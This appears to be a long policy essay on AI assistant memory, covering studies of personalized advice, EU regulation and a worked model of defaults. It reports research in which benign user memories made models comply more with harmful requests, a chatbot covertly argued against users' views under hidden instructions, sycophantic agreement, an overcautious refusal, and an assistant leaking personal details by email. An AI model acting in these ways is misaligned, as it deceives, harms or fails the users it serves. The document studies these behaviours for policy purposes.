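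### When knowing the user makes advice safer

Generic answers aren't always safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and money advice without revealing anything about the user. A language model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, both for an unspecified user and for users with specific profiles. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles, giving the most vulnerable users several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

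The same replies averaged about 5 ("safe") when rated for an unspecified user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable people. For people with few vulnerabilities, they were at least as safe as in the general rating. This is probably the best evidence for leaving memory on by default, since the people who could gain most from it may be the least likely to turn it on.

The researchers then tested how much it helps to tell the model about the user by adding one, three or five facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating of the same replies for an unspecified user.

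It made no significant difference whether the researchers added the five facts that professionals thought most important or the five that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same. This slightly weakens the case for memory, which would be most valuable if people left out the most important facts. But people may disclose less in practice than they say they would, and the user in June typed only five words.

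Kempermann and colleagues put the facts into the question and didn't test memory features. Memory could supply many more than five facts and close more of the gap, or it could make replies more sycophantic and undo the gain. The researchers also didn't check their automated ratings against expert ratings. A model given a profile full of hardship may rate almost any advice lower, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

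### When context makes a harmful request look reasonable

The same information about a user can make a model less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models requests that the models should refuse, with and without memories of a user's everyday life. The memories were harmless, and nobody had planted them to trick the models, but they made the models more likely to treat the requests as innocent and comply. In GPT-4o, the share of harmful replies rose from 14.5% to between 25% and 29%, depending on the memory system. Every memory system tested raised the average rate of harmful replies in all five models, by 16% to 244% relative to the rate without memory.

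The increase was largest when the memories concerned the same part of life as the request. This is worrying for vulnerable users, because a long record of someone's troubles could make a related dangerous request seem understandable. The same record might have made advice on an ordinary question safer. Context can also make a system too strict, as in *PSG-Agent*'s invented resignation case, where a profile of an anxious user led to a refusal.

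Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a step that checks whether personal context is making a harmful request look legitimate, and they kept most of the benefit of personalization. A provider that leaves memory on to help vulnerable users has good reason to include such a check, since those users can't be expected to know that their history might weaken the system's safeguards.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

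Some people worry less about single answers than about an assistant slowly changing its users' opinions over months without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a deliberate version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with many features of commercial chatbots and randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters from three US states to different versions of it.

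Everyone first used an ordinary version of the chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

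The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. By that measure, eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be zero.

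The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the influence grew over time. Users rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

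Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it could produce more information more quickly. A chatbot has much more opportunity to do that in an open conversation than in a passing remark about basic income. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasiveness in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. That is a good reason to doubt claims that assistants are already transforming people's politics, although outsiders would find it hard to see influence spread over millions of private chats.

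### Agreement is different from persuasion

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that small, unnoticed slants in ordinary chats soon add up to large changes of opinion. It doesn't show how much memory would add to the effect, because the researchers didn't compare users whose chatbot had detailed information about them with users whose chatbot didn't. They note, though, that earlier research on tailoring political messages to individuals found modest effects.

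The covert chatbot experiment is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the chatbot argued against its users, whereas a sycophantic assistant agrees with them. Someone told they were right about a quarrel doesn't change their mind, so a survey of opinions before and after would miss the harm, which is that they don't apologize. Kelley and Riedl cite research in which sycophantic replies made people see their own behaviour as more justified and left them less willing to repair a conflict. Users are also probably less likely to leave an assistant that agrees with them than one that repeatedly brings up basic income.

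The effect of a slant also depends on how the subject arises. Basic income came up in passing, but a person who asks whether to quit their job has chosen the subject and wants an answer. In a smaller experiment on the same platform that came closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to some and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. So a slant that users haven't been told about can have a moderate effect when the conversation is about the subject it concerns.

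A personalized answer can also do harm without changing anyone's general opinions. The user in June may ask about the job only once before deciding whether to stay or leave. If old notes make the reply slightly too cautious, most people in that position will probably do what they would have done anyway, but someone who was almost evenly torn could decide differently.

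## How EU law divides the burden between provider and user

Someone who stayed in a job because of an assistant's slightly overcautious advice would find it very hard to prove in court that the advice had harmed them. EU law mostly tries to prevent harm by regulating what providers tell users, how they set up their products and what they may not do. For AI assistants, most of these rules come from three laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry, store or search for information, and gives the largest ones extra duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person.

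Legislators passed all three laws before assistants began to draw on whole chat histories. None contains a rule written for memory, so applying them to it takes some interpretation. Their rules also rest on different assumptions about users. Some help people who read a notice, others help people who look for a setting, and a few help people who do nothing.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

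Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system are told that it is one, unless this would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The exception is therefore based on a fairly capable user.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lower that expectation a good deal. The Commission bases the standard on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers how much an average member of that audience would notice and understand. It must expect less if that audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The exception applies only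 where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding tool sold only to professional developers might qualify, but an assistant open to everyone rarely will, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognize one.

The Commission also bars providers from leaving the notice to the terms and conditions or hiding it under layers of menus. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as when the user is a child, asks for health or financial advice, or may become attached to a companion chatbot. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

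In discussing the "obvious" exception, the European Commission counts people who know little about AI as vulnerable, which comes unusually close to describing the naive user. But they gain only a clearer notice that they are talking to a machine. The user in June presumably knows that already but may not know that ChatGPT has a note about the biopsy, and Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to tell them. In explaining the rule, the Commission mentions personalization only as something that might affect whether people take the system for a human.

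This rule falls short of the Commission's aim, which is for people to adjust their trust in an AI system and avoid relying on it too much. Someone deciding how far to trust job advice would learn much more from "this answer uses notes from March" than from "you are talking to an AI".

Other laws might require such a notice. The Commission points out that Article 50(1) leaves in place the GDPR's information duties and consumer law, which bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. Memory that changes advice could well be one. Consumer law also has a stricter test for practices that are likely to affect only an identifiable group of people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", if the company could have foreseen this. A consumer organisation could try to apply that test to people who don't know that their assistant remembers them, although not knowing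 about a hidden feature isn't really credulity.

In July 2026, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It also gave providers of existing generative systems until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not delay the requirement to notify users.

The Omnibus changed the AI Act's rule on AI literacy much less than the Commission had proposed in 2025. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to see that their staff understood them well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy. Its guidelines, adopted after legislators had agreed on the Omnibus, still describe literacy requirements as applying to companies. Under both the original rule and the amended one, companies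 have to train only the people who operate AI on their behalf, so the Act has never obliged OpenAI to teach its customers how memory works.

### Banned manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Neither ban has an exception for users who consented. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

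These are the AI Act's firmest protections for people who don't understand a system, but their thresholds are high. To apply Article 5(1)(a) to the advice in June, a regulator would have to establish that:

- ChatGPT used a technique of the banned kind;
- the technique appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision;
- the user made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
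- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The regulator wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to distort the decision, because the effect is enough. But an outdated note that makes a reply too cautious is a mistake rather than a manipulative technique, so the case would probably fail before the regulator got to the effect. A company that used notes about a user's insecurities to keep them paying for a companion chatbot would be much more likely to be found in breach.

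The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans count physical, psychological and financial harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, such as personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. A provider could therefore cite its memory page as evidence that its personalization is legitimate. That defence would be fair against a user like Willison but weak against someone who has never heard of the page.

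Article 5(1)(b) applies only if a system exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It doesn't require a manipulative technique. The list doesn't include ignorance of how an assistant works. The Commission accepts temporary unemployment and heavy debt as economic situations, but not loneliness alone, since anyone can be lonely. The user in June might therefore be covered if the divorce had left them deep in debt, but if they were only frightened about the biopsy, they would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

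The harms that personalization seems most likely to cause fall well below these thresholds. An assistant that sides too readily with users in their quarrels may do a little harm to each of a great many people, and a ban that requires significant harm is poorly suited to preventing that.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

A company's duties under the DSA depend on the kind of service it runs. An online platform, such as Facebook, stores information for its users and makes it available to the public. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large" search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine,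 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The decision doesn't cover Claude or Gemini.

These are the DSA articles that matter most for personalization:

| Article | What it requires | Whom it binds | The user it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interface that deceives or manipulates users | Platforms | Someone who can choose well if the design is fair |
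| 26(3) | No ads based on profiling with sensitive data | Platforms | Anyone, whatever they know |
| 27 | An explanation of how recommendations work, and easy access to any alternatives | Platforms | Someone who reads and compares |
| 28 | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | Platforms that minors can use | A child |
| 34 and 35 | Assessing and reducing risks to society | Very large platforms and search engines | No particular user |
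| 38 | At least one option without profiling for each recommender system | Very large platforms and search engines | Someone who looks for the option |

Except for Article 38, the table follows the text that the Council of the European Union issued in September 2022, shortly before the law was published. The Council's text of Article 38 names only platforms, but the wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* and a European Parliament summary also include search engines.

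Because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, several of the rules that would most help naive users do not apply to it. Article 25 lets the Commission issue guidelines on interfaces that make one choice more prominent or keep asking users to reconsider a choice they have already made. A provider could use both methods to pressure people who had left memory off to turn it on. Article 26(3) bars platforms from using a profile of someone's health to choose their ads, whether or not that person has found the relevant setting. Its absence matters more now because OpenAI announced, a few weeks before the designation, that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. The GDPR still restricts such ads by requiring consent, but users may consent without understanding what they are agreeing to.

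ChatGPT might be a platform as well. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that it is a hybrid, because paying users can create custom GPTs, which are their own versions of ChatGPT, and publish them for any registered user. If they are right, Articles 25 to 28, which don't depend on a designation, already apply to that part of ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature that can't work without ChatGPT, and the DSA's definition of a platform excludes some features of that kind. Private chats are further from the definition because nobody publishes them, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that users' prompts don't currently meet it.

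### Whether Article 38 covers memory

Three definitions determine whether Article 38, seemingly the obvious rule here, entitles the user in June to an answer that ignores their past.

The first is profiling, which the DSA defines as the GDPR does. A background summary that says a user worries about money is an evaluation of their economic situation, so it very probably counts as profiling. A note that a teacher prefers 50-minute lessons is a less clear case, though using it to predict what the teacher will want next probably counts too.

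The second is "recommender system", which probably covers ChatGPT's selection of web sources. The DSA defines the term as an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest specific information to users or to put information in order. Read literally, this leaves out search engines, but Article 38's mention of them would then have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The definition also refers to the results of a search. Because ChatGPT can use memories to word a search query, an option without profiling would have to keep memories out of the query.

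The advice itself is harder to classify. When ChatGPT advises someone to stay in their job until they have other health insurance, it arguably suggests specific information. But it composes that advice, whereas a recommender system typically picks from existing items. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 list recommender systems among those that don't interact directly with people, and chatbots among those that do. The guidelines concern a different law and aren't binding, but they suggest that the Commission doesn't think of a conversation as a recommendation.

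The third is the designated service. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that its decision doesn't appear to separate the search function from the rest. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. But according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Lorente and Gardhouse would treat even a chat without web access as a kind of search, because it meets the same need for information.

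Under the narrow view, the protection would apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. ChatGPT starts searches on its own, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. The same question about quitting a job might therefore be covered one day and not the next, and the user would have no reason to notice the difference.

Article 38 therefore probably applies to memory when it affects web results, but probably not when it affects an ordinary reply. Even the broadest reading would change little for naive users, because Article 38 requires an option without profiling but lets the provider choose the default. ChatGPT already lets people turn memory off or open an unpersonalized temporary chat. The DSA's rule that such an option must be "directly and easily accessible" is in Article 27, which applies to platforms.

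### What OpenAI has to assess

Articles 34 and 35 may do more for people who never look for an option, because the duties they impose don't depend on what users understand. OpenAI will have to assess, at least once a year, the risks its service creates for fundamental rights, including privacy and consumer protection, and for users' physical and mental well-being. It has to consider its algorithms and data practices, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

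The duty covers the search engine and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one of these. If so, OpenAI would have to examine how memory changes advice, including before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A change as large as the background summaries of June 2026 might then need an assessment before launch.

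This approach has a weakness, because the company writes the first assessment of its own product. Independent auditors check that assessment every year, but Article 35 lets the company choose from a wide range of measures, including giving users more information. OpenAI could identify a risk in its memory feature and respond with another notice.

The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study risks to society. They could ask how many Europeans have ever changed ChatGPT's memory setting. They might also be able to compare replies to the same questions with and without stored notes. OpenAI could withhold data that would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, but it would then have to propose an alternative.

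### A choice that has to last

In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Users could switch to a feed without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled one whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. On October 2, 2025, shortly before the Dutch elections, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. It also held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

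The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they moved around or reopened the app, and to make the option easy to reach. Meta argued the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta made them for most users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. By then Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it said it would contest it in separate proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

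The appeal also gives some idea of what the judges expected of users. Bits of Freedom complained that on some screens people could reach the unprofiled feed only through a small "v" next to the words "For You". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal thought it plausible enough that Instagram users would recognize a common symbol for a menu. Many users would, but they also need to know that the menu offers an unprofiled feed and why they might want it.

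The same principle would be useful for memory. If someone turns memory off, a redesign shouldn't turn it back on. Someone who occasionally wants unpersonalized answers has to open a temporary chat each time, a milder version of what the court objected to. But the orders bind only Meta, cover only Dutch users, rest largely on an article that applies to platforms, and help only people who have already made a choice. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use more control if they get it. The Commission doesn't seem to know either, since in August 2025 it was looking for a contractor to help find out, among other things, how often people switch to a recommender system without profiling.

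### Safer defaults for minors

The DSA relies much more on defaults when the user is a child. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on Article 28 recommending that platforms give minors the most protective privacy and safety settings by default. Under the guidelines, platforms shouldn't encourage minors to weaken those settings, and should turn off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay. Platforms with an AI chatbot also shouldn't activate it automatically for minors.

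The guidelines are based on the assumption that children will mostly leave the settings alone and may be easily persuaded to change them. The same could be said of many adults facing a memory prompt. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it checks whether a platform complies with Article 28.

Article 28 doesn't oblige a platform to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. This limits the profiling of adults that age prediction can involve, but a platform may then not know which accounts need the safer settings. Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to talk to, looks much like a platform. As a search engine, ChatGPT falls outside Article 28, though OpenAI has to include risks to minors in its risk assessment.

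### Data protection by default

The GDPR comes closest to a rule about memory, because it regulates defaults directly and applies to assistants of any size on the EU market. Article 25(2) requires an organization to process, by default, "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". This covers how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it keeps them and who has access. The rule is designed to protect users even if they read nothing and change no settings.

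Whether this means that memory must be off depends on how the provider describes its purpose. Storing notes about a biopsy in March is hardly necessary for answering a question about a job, but it is necessary almost by definition for providing an assistant that gets to know the user over the years. If providers could choose any purpose they liked, they could therefore justify any default.

EU law limits when a company can rely on its contract with the user to justify personalization. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepts that personalization can be a necessary part of some online services, depending on what an average user would expect and whether the service could work without it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that personalized content was necessary for a social network, however useful people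 might find it. Defaults are a separate question, but "necessary" presumably means much the same there.

On this test, the off switch weakens the provider's case. If ChatGPT works for people who turn memory off, then memory isn't strictly necessary for a working assistant. Some users do expect memory, which is the provider's best answer, but others expect it to last for only one chat.

Article 25(2) therefore strongly supports leaving background summaries and inferred traits off by default. It is a much weaker argument against saving a note at the user's request, because the user has chosen the purpose. Company practice doesn't settle how to read the rule, since OpenAI and Google chose different defaults in the UK, which has kept its own version of the GDPR with a similar article.

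The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This could help the user in June more than any setting. The provider can't know that the biopsy came back clear, but without asking the user anything, it can date the note, stop presenting an old worry as a current one, or delete the note after a while. Zaman and Hoque's example of an undated note about a cough is the kind of record this rule should discourage.

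### What counts as agreement

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The GDPR lists six, of which three could plausibly cover memory:

| Legal basis | What it would mean for memory | What it expects of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Off until the user agrees | To understand the request and decide |
| Contract | On without asking, but only where memory is necessary for the service | To know roughly what service they signed up for |
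| Legitimate interests | On by default if the provider's interests aren't outweighed by the user's, with a right to object | To find out about it and object if they mind |

For ordinary data, the GDPR lets the provider choose a legal basis for processing, and that choice largely determines whether the default is opt-in or opt-out. The provider bears the burden of justifying its choice to a regulator if challenged, but a passive user has no way to tell whether the justification is sound.

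Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that a preselected box doesn't count as consent. The provider must be able to prove that people agreed, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

In practice, regulators judge whether consent is "informed" by whether the provider explained itself clearly, not by whether the user understood, so the requirement protects naive users less than it seems to. Because people pay little attention to notices, many who give valid consent will be unable to say what they agreed to.

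### Sensitive notes

The GDPR is stricter about certain kinds of data. Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions do not include legitimate interests, and the most realistic one for a commercial assistant is the user's explicit consent.

Notes from the same person can fall on different sides of the line:

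| Note | Is it sensitive under Article 9? |
|---|---|
| "Had a biopsy in March, awaiting result." | Yes, it concerns health |
| "Is going through a divorce." | Not by itself |
| "Worries about money." | No, though many people would consider it private |
| "Has stopped drinking wine." | Possibly, if it points to a pregnancy, an illness or a religion |
| "Partner takes antidepressants." | Yes, and the partner may never have used the assistant |

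The Court of Justice reads the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that information can be sensitive even if it reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly, and in 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data. A system that infers traits from ordinary chats could easily end up with sensitive data that nobody typed. A user also can't consent on behalf of the partner in the last row.

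A user who asks about a biopsy clearly wants the assistant to use that information in its reply. It is much less clear that they agree to the assistant storing it, or using it in job advice three months later. These are different purposes, and consent has to be specific. Claude's memory fits Article 9 fairly well because it leaves out health information until the user allows it, but consent through a single switch for health, religion and politics is less clearly specific than consent through separate switches would be.

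ChatGPT's older memory fits less well with the EU rule against storing health data without explicit consent. Dash and colleagues found health information in many people's entries but few explicit requests to save anything. Some of those people may have agreed in another way, so this doesn't prove a violation, but the rule had not kept health information out of their entries.

Article 9 therefore bars providers from using the data when a user does nothing, because silence does not count as consent, but it works as an ordinary opt-in for users who click yes.

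### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR alongside the AI Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system even though the company tried to avoid collecting them.

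For memory, the word "operate" may matter most, because it could strengthen the case for turning memory on by default and leaving users to object. The new exception would probably not cover health notes that a company saves deliberately, since the company can't say it tried to avoid them. It might cover a diagnosis that ended up in a background summary by accident. These changes have no effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on them.

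The planned Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law, and the Commission has named manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization among its subjects. Its main advantage here is that consumer law applies to any company that deals with consumers, including one that runs an assistant, whereas the DSA's ban on manipulative design covers only online platforms. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate the text, and companies usually get time to adapt. The GDPR began to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it.

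## Warnings, defaults and limits compared on one population

EU law uses notices, defaults and bans side by side. A small calculation can compare their effects on the same group of people. All the numbers are invented to show the logic, and a unit is a rough measure of how much better or worse off someone is.

Suppose an assistant with memory has 1,000 users. Of these, 100 are active and choose the setting they want, and the other 900 are passive.

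### Why the default depends on passive users

Let v be the benefit of memory to a user minus the harm, and let c be the effort of changing the setting. A user with memory off gets 0.

| User | Memory on by default | Memory off by default | On minus off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, wants it on | v | v − c | +c |
| Active, wants it off | −c | 0 | −c |
| Passive | v | 0 | v |

Active users end up with the same setting under either default, so the default affects only whether they have to make the effort. Adding up the last column for everybody, memory should be on by default when:

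(total v of passive users) + c × (active users who want it on − active users who want it off) > 0

Suppose 60 active users want memory on, 40 want it off, and switching takes 1 unit of effort. The second term is then only 20. If we ignore it, on by default is better than off by default exactly when the average v among passive users is positive. This condition is a simple case of a result that *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) derives and applies to pension saving. The paper's version also covers people who would leave one default but put up with the other.

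Averaging over all users can make a harmful default look beneficial. Suppose the 60 active users who want memory on gain 15 units each, or 900 in total, while the passive users together lose 450. With memory on by default, users gain on average. But those 60 users would have turned memory on anyway, so the default's main effect is the passive users' loss of 450 units.

Companies can easily study the wrong group, because the people who chose a feature are the easiest to ask about it. In a separate paper, Goldin and Reck warn that when people's choices depend on the default, those choices are doubtful evidence of what is good for them.

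Counting how many people switch doesn't solve the problem. In this example, 40 people would leave the "on" default and 60 would leave "off", so a designer minimizing switches would turn memory on. Those counts would be the same whether passive users gained 450 or lost 450. Picking the default that fewest people leave is a common rule of thumb, but Bernheim (2020) notes that earlier studies justify it only under restrictive conditions.

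### A small gain and a rare harm

Now suppose each of the 900 passive users gains 2 units from memory, and 3% of them also suffer a harm of 50. The average net gain is 2 − 0.03 × 50 = +0.5 and the total is +450, so memory should be on by default, even though 27 people each have a net loss of 48.

If 5% suffer the harm, the average is −0.5 and the total is −450, so memory should be off. Leaving it off gives 0 in both cases. The answer changes at 4%, where the average gain equals the average harm.

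That is a small difference for such an important choice to depend on. Experiments on sycophancy and irrelevant notes count bad replies rather than people harmed, so a provider can't use them to work out which side of such a threshold its users are on.

At 3%, the 873 people who gained got enough to compensate the 27 who lost and have 450 units left over, so a defender of the default could argue that everyone got a good bet. But the passive users never agreed to the bet, and nobody can compensate the 27 without knowing who they are.

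### Who heeds the warning

Suppose the provider leaves memory on but adds a warning, and 90 of the passive users switch it off, regardless of their own risk. At 3%, they give up an average of 0.5 units each, so the total falls by 45. At 5%, they avoid an average loss of 0.5 units each, so the total rises by 45. The warning has the same effect as changing the default for a random tenth of the passive users.

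Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call this "uninformed opt-out". Clicking takes much less effort than finding out what suits you, so many people click without finding out. In US pensions, they report, about 60% of employees opted out of a default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of a default of saving 3% of their pay. Even the better informed knew far less than the decision required.

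If all 27 people at risk heed the warning and no one else does, each avoids a net loss of 48 and the total rises by 1,296. A warning therefore helps to the extent that the people who heed it are the ones at risk.

The warning doesn't have to be very accurate to raise the total. Everyone who heeds it by switching off gives up 2 units, but those at risk also avoid a harm of 50, so the total rises if more than 4% of those who switch off are at risk. If 90 people switch off, it is enough for four of them to be at risk.

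Some warnings have more effect on people who need them less. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which "inattentives" drink too much sugar and ignore health labels, while "health nuts" already drink the right amount and cut back too far in response. In the paper's online experiment with real drinks, labels also reduced demand more among people whose choices were less biased to begin with. The paper estimates that the labels still did slightly more good than harm where drinks were untaxed, but that graphic warnings did less good than a plain nutrition label, even though they reduced demand more.

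Similarly, a notice about memory could persuade someone like Willison to turn memory off but fail to reach someone too worried about a biopsy to read it. If none of the 90 were at risk, the total would fall by 180. Reading the notice also takes effort. If that effort took a tenth of a unit from each passive user, the total would fall by another 90.

Requiring everyone to choose raises the same issue. If all 900 people knew their own risk, the total at 3% would be 1,746 before subtracting the effort of deciding. That would exceed the total for the on-by-default setting as long as the effort came to less than 1.44 units per person. If people guessed, with half choosing each setting, the total would be only 225.

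Goldin and Reck show that forcing people to choose can be the best policy or the worst, depending on how much of their apparent reluctance to choose reflects a real burden. For the pension plan they studied, forcing a choice was best if the real burden was below about $160 for the median employee, assuming employees chose well.

### What a limit adds

If the provider instead leaves memory on with a built-in limit that keeps 80% of the benefit and removes 80% of the harm, each passive user gains 1.6 units, and those at risk also suffer a harm of 10 units. When 3% of passive users are at risk, the total is 900 × 1.6 − 27 × 10 = 1,170 units.

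| Design | Total if 3% are at risk | Total if 5% are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | 0 | 0 |
| On by default | 450 | −450 |
| On, and 90 people heed a warning regardless of risk | 405 | −405 |
| On, and exactly those at risk heed a warning | 1,746 | 1,710 |
| On, with the limit | 1,170 | 990 |

The perfect warning has the highest totals, but it works only if everyone at risk recognizes their own situation, which naive users can't do. Knowing how common the harm is matters much less with the limit, because its total stays high at both rates.

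All this depends on the two figures of 80%, and real limits may fall well short of them.

### Limits that miss their target

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested a limit on which memories reach the model. A language model first splits each memory into parts and labels them, separating, for example, a preference from a factual claim. Fixed rules then determine which parts may enter the context for the current question.

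The limit cut failures from 45.2% to 20.4% on factual questions where a stored preference could mislead the model. On questions that called for a stored preference, it raised the share of replies that failed to use it from 14.7% to 20.0%. When a stored claim contradicted evidence supplied with the question, the limit reduced failures much less, from 91.7% to 84.0%. A simpler filter, which admitted memories by their relevance to the question, did not significantly change failures on the factual questions and raised the share of missed preferences to 22.7%.

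The next table applies these results to the example, treating the fall in failures as harm removed and the preferences still used as benefit kept. It also includes the strict similarity filter that Pulipaka and colleagues tested against sycophancy. The conversion is crude, since a failed reply may harm nobody.

| Limit and the harm it faces | Harm removed | Benefit kept | Total if 3% are at risk |
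|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and rules, misleading preferences | 55% | 94% | About 1,080 |
| Labelling and rules, contradicted claims | 8% | 94% | About 450 |
| Relevance filter, misleading preferences | None | 91% | About 280 |
| Strict similarity filter, sycophancy | 84% | 4% | About −150 |

Without any limit the total is 450. A limit that greatly reduces one harm can therefore do nothing against another. The strictest filter is worse than turning memory off. A provider that advertises a limit should say which harm it reduces, by how much, and what users lose.

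### Harm to other people

Memory can also harm people who don't use it. In a proof-of-concept test by Jarin and colleagues in which Gemini could send emails, 59 of the 83 invented personal details reached an outside recipient at least once. Some of these details were about relatives, such as their names.

Suppose each user's memory does an average of 1 unit of harm to other people. At 3%, the total for passive users falls from +450 to −450, so memory should be off by default. But active users who turn memory on do the same harm to others under either default. A warning helps only if users care enough about those other people to act on it. A limit, such as keeping stored details out of emails unless the user puts them there, applies to everyone's memory.

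### When vulnerable users gain the most

The comparison so far assumes that people at risk gain no more from memory than anyone else, which is probably unrealistic. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US, and seven welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body into later chats. The researchers call memory an accessibility feature for some of them, and write that designers who weaken it "should notice who pays for that choice".

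Some of the problems affected the same people. One participant had mentioned that caregivers set things out in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water in the evening, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there.

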